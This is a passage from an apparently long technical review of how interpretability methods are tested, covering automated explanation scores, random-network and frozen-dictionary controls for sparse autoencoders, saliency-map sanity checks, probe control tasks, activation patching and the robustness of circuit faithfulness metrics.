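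The language models do not seem to have exploited this flaw. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of the one original scorer that could be rerun changed by only 0.001. In a separate test on text without such clues, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it read the real explanation and at 0.013 when it read a shuffled one. The explanations therefore carry real information, and Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score a rule can get without reading the explanation.

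Researchers have also found that dictionaries with random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones, a result that the next section covers.

### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers treat an explanation as a hypothesis and look for text that might refute it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Researchers can revise an explanation after finding counterexamples, let an AI agent design its own tests, or check whether the same explanation fits unrelated latents equally well.

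The choice of inactive examples matters a great deal because random text is easy to reject. Almost any explanation of a latent that activates on legal text will rule out a recipe. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder inactive examples from passages that activate a similar latent. It also draws active examples from all four quarters of the latent's activation range, and has two language models from different companies test each other's explanations. These changes answer much of Huang and colleagues' objection about precision and recall, but they do not address causal effect, which requires an intervention.

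*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) returns to human judges. Five medical experts read explanations of latents from a medical search model and judged whether each of 30 passages would activate the latent. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. The latents came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the study confirms that top-scoring explanations make sense to experts but can't show how well the score works for lower-scoring ones.

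### Automatic labels for image units

Vision researchers had automated the labeling of units before Bills and colleagues did so for language. MILAN, published by Evan Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, writes a short description of the image regions that activate a unit. It chooses wording that is much more likely for those regions than for images in general, which makes generic descriptions less likely. CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, followed in 2023. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the method uses CLIP to find the one that best fits the unit's activations. Neither method needs labeled images to describe a new unit.

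A later system called MAIA uses a language model to run experiments. The model proposes an explanation, generates or edits pictures to test it, and tries again based on how the unit responds. Such tests are easier in vision, where a small edit can change only one property of a picture.

Human checks of these labels had the same weakness as the language scores, because raters usually saw only a unit's top images. If a unit responds only to dogs but is labeled "animals", all of those images will fit the label even though it is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the first version of *Beyond Top Activations*, instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labeled concept across a whole dataset. Paying three people to check every image would have cost about $600 per explanation,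 or $108,000 in total. The team cut the total to $720 by sampling the images likely to affect the result most and correcting for raters' mistakes.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, the best labels came from a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat newer methods in which language models write the description. The researchers' estimates for individual units are still rough, and they expected errors of 20% to 25% in the correlations.

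### Captioned image patches

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, applied the full procedure of Bills and colleagues to image models. As a substitute for tokens, they divided each picture into a four-by-four grid and had a vision-language model caption each of the 16 patches. The rest of the method works as it does for text. An explainer reads the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activate a latent, and writes an explanation. A simulator reads this explanation and the captions for ten more pictures, five of which strongly activate the latent, and predicts the activation on each patch.

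As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions between patches. The average score fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

They also ran a survey with two latents, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw the pictures themselves, wrote their own explanations and predicted activations on a three-point scale. After exclusions, 16 people and 14 pictures remained. Across these pictures, the language model's score and the average human score had a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, because there were so few pictures.

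This correlation shows some agreement between the language model and the participants about which pictures are easy. Part of it may come from both doing better on water than on branches. Developers want to know whether the score ranks latents as people would, and two latents are too few to show this. The language model also outscored the average participant on both latents, by 0.66 to 0.51 for branches and 0.88 to 0.63 for water, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person could make the same predictions.

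Captions lose information too. Most of the explanations used generic terms, and a fixed grid can cut an object in half. A low score might therefore reflect a poor caption, a weak explainer or an unclear latent, and the score doesn't show which. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer models could examine the pictures directly.

The researchers then compared their score with six common SAE metrics, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the similarity between dictionary directions. They trained three types of SAE on three image models and three datasets, which gave 27 combinations. Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what they expected. The new score did not correlate strongly with any of the other six. They concluded that no single metric is enough to establish that an SAE is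 interpretable.

That conclusion is reasonable, but some of the disagreement comes from how they computed the metrics. One metric, connectivity, was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, and a number that hardly varies can't track anything else. Another, the monosemanticity score, should be high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. With $\tilde a_i$ as the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $S_{ij}$ as the similarity of two images, their formula is

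$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,S_{ij}$$

The sum is divided by the number of all image pairs, including pairs of images that do not activate the latent. Suppose a latent is fully active on 10 identical images out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. Its score is only 90/999,000, or about 0.00009, even though the images that activate it are identical. The formula penalizes latents for activating rarely, but SAEs are meant to produce latents that activate rarely.

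The SAEs were also unusually dense. In the "vanilla" SAEs, which use the basic design with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, about half of the 12,288 latents were active at a time. The image models described each patch with at most 768 numbers, which these SAEs replaced with about 6,000. In the language SAEs that Paulo and colleagues explained, fewer than 60 latents were active at once. The vanilla SAEs still averaged between 0.15 and 0.35 on the new score, well above the TopK SAEs, which had a fifth of their latents active and averaged between 0.02 and 0.16. The metrics might agree better on sparse SAEs.

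## Random controls and repeat runs

If a method gives nearly the same result on a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, the result is not evidence of what the trained network learned. In vision, the best-known version of this test examines saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels.

### Image classifiers with random weights

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the score $S$ of a class changes with pixel $x_i$. Many variants followed, and researchers often judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several of them. They replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized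 more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if a map explains how a network recognizes things, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random.

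Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and "gradient times input", had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values in their maps vanished almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. Both methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible because it was in the input.

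Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. Edges often coincide with whatever seems relevant to the class, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the images. On images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Its original failure may therefore have come partly from images with one obvious object and little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text. Vision researchers still use the checks on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

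### Random labels for probes

Language researchers had a similar problem with probes, the small classifiers they train on a network's activations. Activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, so a flexible enough probe can memorize each word's part of speech even if the network does not represent that information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorize. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech used in the real task. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

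They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorize nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making each word's identity easier to read. Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity leaves open whether the network has the property.

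Critics accepted the need for a baseline but disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time. The control may therefore be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers switched to a randomized model. The control therefore partly measures the network's activations, not only the probe as intended. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure based on how compactly a probe can describe the labels, which does not require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

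Hewitt and Liang intended control tasks to complement an older baseline, training the same probe on random representations. That baseline is more similar to randomizing an image classifier's weights than control tasks are.

### Dictionaries from untrained language models

Some early researchers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also used random models as a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) with comparing trained and random models. Two examples can't establish how common the control was, but they show that researchers didn't entirely drop it when they moved to language models.

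Heap and colleagues made the comparison across a whole family of models, Pythia, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

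They then took 100 latents from each SAE and scored explanations of them by fuzzing, the task with marked words. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained one, and only the noise version did much worse. In layer 24 of a fully randomized model, for example, one latent responded to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960. Others were less clear, such as a latent in layer 28 that responded to "duct" in words like "conducted" and "abducted" and scored 0.683.

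A random network can yield a "vegetables" latent because it still gives each token a consistent vector. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are new, but $z$ is the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still find it. Real layers are not purely linear, however, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with a ReLU make activations sparser. They did not settle which effect matters more.

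They suspected that the random models had only simple latents, and measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in randomized models it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate explanations.

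The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Fuzzing is easy when a latent responds to one word, so a dictionary that only lists vocabulary can score very well. The score also depended little on the SAE's size. On Pythia-1B, some SAEs had only twice as many latents as the model's activations had dimensions, with only four active at a time. They reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs but scored about the same.

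Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough evidence that SAEs have found learned computations. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its current title refers only to the metrics.

### Known features that SAEs missed

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE itself, beginning with artificial activations whose features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

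$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. They gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, then checked how closely the nearest latent matched each feature. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

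When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK latent.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared about once in 316,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, which largely explains how an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest.

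The test was hard, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real language model mostly had far fewer active latents, about one for every 14 dimensions in their main comparison. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the version with equally frequent features could be solved. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the other three did much worse despite explaining at least 77% of the variance.

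### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

There is no list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which one part stayed random. When the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, is frozen, the SAE can learn only when to use each random direction. Freezing the encoder fixes what each latent responds to, apart from a threshold, so the SAE can learn only the directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at least 0.8.

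These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

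The probing test finds the single latent that best separates texts with a property, such as the profession of the person described, and measures how accurately that latent classifies texts. The editing test swaps the values of selected latents to change one fact in the model's answers but not others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also scored explanations of 200 latents by detection, using 100 texts for each latent.

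They summarize the comparison as 0.87 for the frozen versions against 0.90 for the trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each frozen figure comes from whichever version did best on that test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on editing but did worse on probing.

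The editing scores also need a baseline of about 0.5. An edit that changes nothing should score about that much, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the editing test hardly distinguished a working SAE from a useless one. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, while one frozen SAE with zero explained variance and chance accuracy on probing scored 0.485.

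Over all the models, layers and designs, with three training runs of each, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that the controls matched them overall. But a probing score of 0.72 doesn't prove that an SAE's features are meaningful, because random directions can reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

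### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen result invites an objection, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. A direction $d$ at that limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ can be any direction at right angles to it. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can point $v$ at the feature and raise the similarity to about 0.6. The latent would then carry a good deal of information that it had learned.

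Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance that any latent could point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a perfect match but not a partial one. Their experiments with tighter limits answer the objection better. In the table below, the second column shows the greatest similarity a latent could reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. The last row shows a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

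| Required similarity to start | Greatest similarity to a new feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing accuracy was no lower with completely frozen directions than with partly frozen ones, so the small learned movements that partial freezing allows do not explain the probing result. They seem to matter much more for editing. The editing score fell only slightly as the researchers restricted movement, then dropped from 0.681 to 0.562 when they froze the directions completely. The score with partly frozen directions is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough for editing.

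Korznikov and colleagues also observed that an ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training and 0.86 by the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions were still close to where they had started. They hypothesize that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

They made a smaller comparison on the image model CLIP, using published SAEs and untrained copies. They looked at photographs from four levels of each latent's activation, not just the strongest. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the latents by eye and did not score them. A later section covers metrics for image models that do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones.

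### Repeating the training

Researchers can also train an SAE twice on the same activations with different random seeds. If the SAE's dictionary lists the features the network uses, both runs should find roughly the same ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to initialization.

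Benchmark scores can hide this kind of disagreement. For the fully trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, explained variance had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across three seeds. The runs therefore reconstructed the activations about equally well, but two quite different dictionaries could both do that. Probing and editing scores varied more, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.049. A later section describes how much changing the seed affects SAEBench scores.

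Disagreement between seeds is strong evidence against treating one dictionary as a complete list of the network's features, but weaker evidence against any particular latent, which may appear in every run. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the network learned a feature. Two SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights might both learn a latent for "vegetables", because the word is in the data.

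### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about 500 of 10,000 locations would pass by chance.

*Go Figure* (2025) points out that this study argued only for correcting for multiple comparisons, though people often misquote it as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. SAE researchers face a related problem when they pick the best of tens of thousands of latents. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that chance matches alone can raise probing scores.

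*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would run their whole method on $B$ randomized copies of the network and compare the resulting scores $T_b$ with the score $T$ from the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b : T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where the top line counts the random copies that score at least as well as the real network. If none of 20 copies does, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

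The researchers applied this test to probes, using 100 randomized copies of the network for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in BERT's middle layers. The researchers caution that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already in the embeddings and survives random layers, so the useful measure is how much the trained network adds.

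The third case was a claim that language models learn a map of the world. The researchers took a version of Pythia with 160 million weights, kept its trained embeddings, and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted the locations of places with an $R^2$ (the share of variance it accounts for) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the model, and the trained layers did better than the random ones by a clearly significant margin. The results still supported the claim, but guessing would have been a misleading baseline because the embeddings already contained so much information about location.

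*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not call for such tests in exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, or in studies of what people understand. It also calls passing them a low bar, because several explanations can remain possible even when a method beats every random copy. The paper gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ that each copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output correct, so the remaining unit alone seems to be the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since both have one unit. Forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does help. The output becomes 1, whereas a circuit containing only the other unit would give 0, so each single-unit circuit can be ruled out this way.

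## Interventions on a network's internal activity

A random control can show that a finding depends on what a network learned, but not that the network uses what was found. To test this, researchers change something inside the network and see how the output changes. Vision researchers were doing this before anyone had traced a circuit in a transformer, and they ran into several problems that language researchers later faced too.

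### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits, one on small color pictures and one on ImageNet. They wanted to know whether units with a clear preference for one class matter most. They measured the preference as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

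where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that activates for a single class scores 1.

Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Its correlation with the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the network for small pictures it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that research on highly selective units, including activation maximization, might be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes. A curve unit helps with many classes and would score low on this measure, so their result is weak evidence about whether curve units matter.

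*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined accuracy on each class separately, because an average over many classes can hide a large loss on one of them. Some units were important for particular classes. As a control, the researchers rotated the space of activations at random and ablated the resulting directions. Single units were more specialized than these directions, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy.

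If two units do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, whichever output is measured, so both look useless. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason single-unit ablations can mislead.

To remove a unit from a network, researchers must choose what value to put in place of its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This is plausible in a network with ReLUs, where a unit outputs zero whenever it is off. Researchers studying language models later came to prefer averages.

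*Zoom In* edited networks for a different purpose, to test an existing explanation. In his 2020 talk, Olah asked how his team could know they weren't fooling themselves. His two answers were the handmade curve units and edits to circuits. When the team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. His slides give no error rates, but the test is well designed because the explanation predicted which pictures the network would get wrong. A general drop in accuracy would have been much weaker evidence.

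### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units whose active regions overlapped with objects in the picture, such as trees. Overlap is only a correlation, so they then forced sets of units off and on. Their measure of the average causal effect of a set $U$ on a type of object $c$ is

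$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the picture with them forced off, and $s_c$ marks the places where a separate program finds the object. If trees cover 30% of the pictures with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. The researchers also divided by how common the object normally is, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

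Objects usually depended on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for a set of 20 units, out of the 512 in a layer, for each kind of object. In pictures of conference rooms, turning off the set for people, curtains or windows removed most of them, but turning off the set for tables or chairs only shrank them. Forcing the door units on in pictures of churches added doors that suited the building in size and style, but no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. Later layers apparently cancelled the change in those places, and Bau and colleagues could not explain how. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that when trees are removed from the church pictures, the generator fills in the walls and windows behind them.

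Bau and colleagues included a particularly good control in one experiment. They spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws in the network's pictures, then ablated them. A standard measure of realism, on which lower is better, improved from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units instead gave a score of 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the pictures made after the random ablation.

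Side effects are also easy to see in generated pictures, where a viewer can check that the trees are gone and the church is still there. But most of the language experiments below measure only the scores of one or two words.

### Activation patching

Ablation shows what a network loses without a component. Activation patching can show what information the component carries. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

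1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved one.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt named. To measure partial effects, researchers take the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and calculate how much of it the patch restores:

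$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 after patching. The recovery is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8. A patch with no effect would leave the difference at −1, giving a recovery of 0.

The two prompts have the same grammar and both should be completed with a city, so patching reveals only the components that distinguish the landmarks, not those that make the next word a city.

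Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of method can change the conclusion. When they patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the one from swapping landmarks. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping words. They also prefer to measure the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, because that probability is often already near zero on the corrupted prompt and so can't reveal a component that lowers it further.

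### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the office, John handed a letter to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, Mary. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, ranks the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to 26 heads.

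The heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The induction heads described earlier also take part, but here they signal the repeated name instead of continuing a pattern.

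Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using a refinement called path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, whereas path patching changes only what the head sends along chosen routes, which separates the head's direct effects from its indirect ones. To test what individual heads do, they also simulated a name mover attending to a name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

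They then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is working, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model. To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with its average activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average retains the grammar but not the information about which name was repeated.

| Test | What should hold | Result |
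|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit performs like the model, so $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference |
| Completeness | They still match after losing the same heads $K$, so $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small | Small gaps for random sets and whole groups of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets chosen by a search |
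| Minimality | Each head $v$ makes a difference once some set $K$ is gone | Every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total |

Wang and colleagues added the completeness test because disabling all three name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup heads, took over the job. They guessed that the model had developed these heads because its training included dropout, which disables random parts of a network. The same redundancy had troubled vision researchers, but here there was the added complication that the backup heads stay mostly idle until they are needed.

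The circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, so some of the mechanism is still missing or misunderstood. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have distinguished them. The study also left the MLP layers unexplained. Removing most of them one at a time did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed together.

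Wang and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John, the name that was already repeated, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

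### Faithfulness scores and small choices

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the figure of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They repeated the measurement with small variations. They switched off connections between heads instead of whole heads, took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and ablated at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

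A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating a percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. The scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

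Miller and colleagues argue that the method of ablation partly defines the task; they don't conclude that the circuit is wrong. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, and the circuit then has to supply it. In a small transformer whose program was known in advance, whether one connection belonged to the "true" circuit also depended on the ablation method. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues examined each used a different procedure, which makes their scores hard to compare.

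*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are, although the result depends on which inputs they sampled. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, in which an automatic method kept 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because the circuit scored low even on the sentences it was found on, this is weak evidence about how well good circuits generalize, but it shows that automatic discovery can fail on a task researchers have studied for years.

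### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to look for facts inside language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model they traced gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. With noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$ at one token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and measure how much of the probability returns:

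$$\text{tracing effect}=p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noised prompt},\,v_{(t,\ell)})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noised prompt})$$

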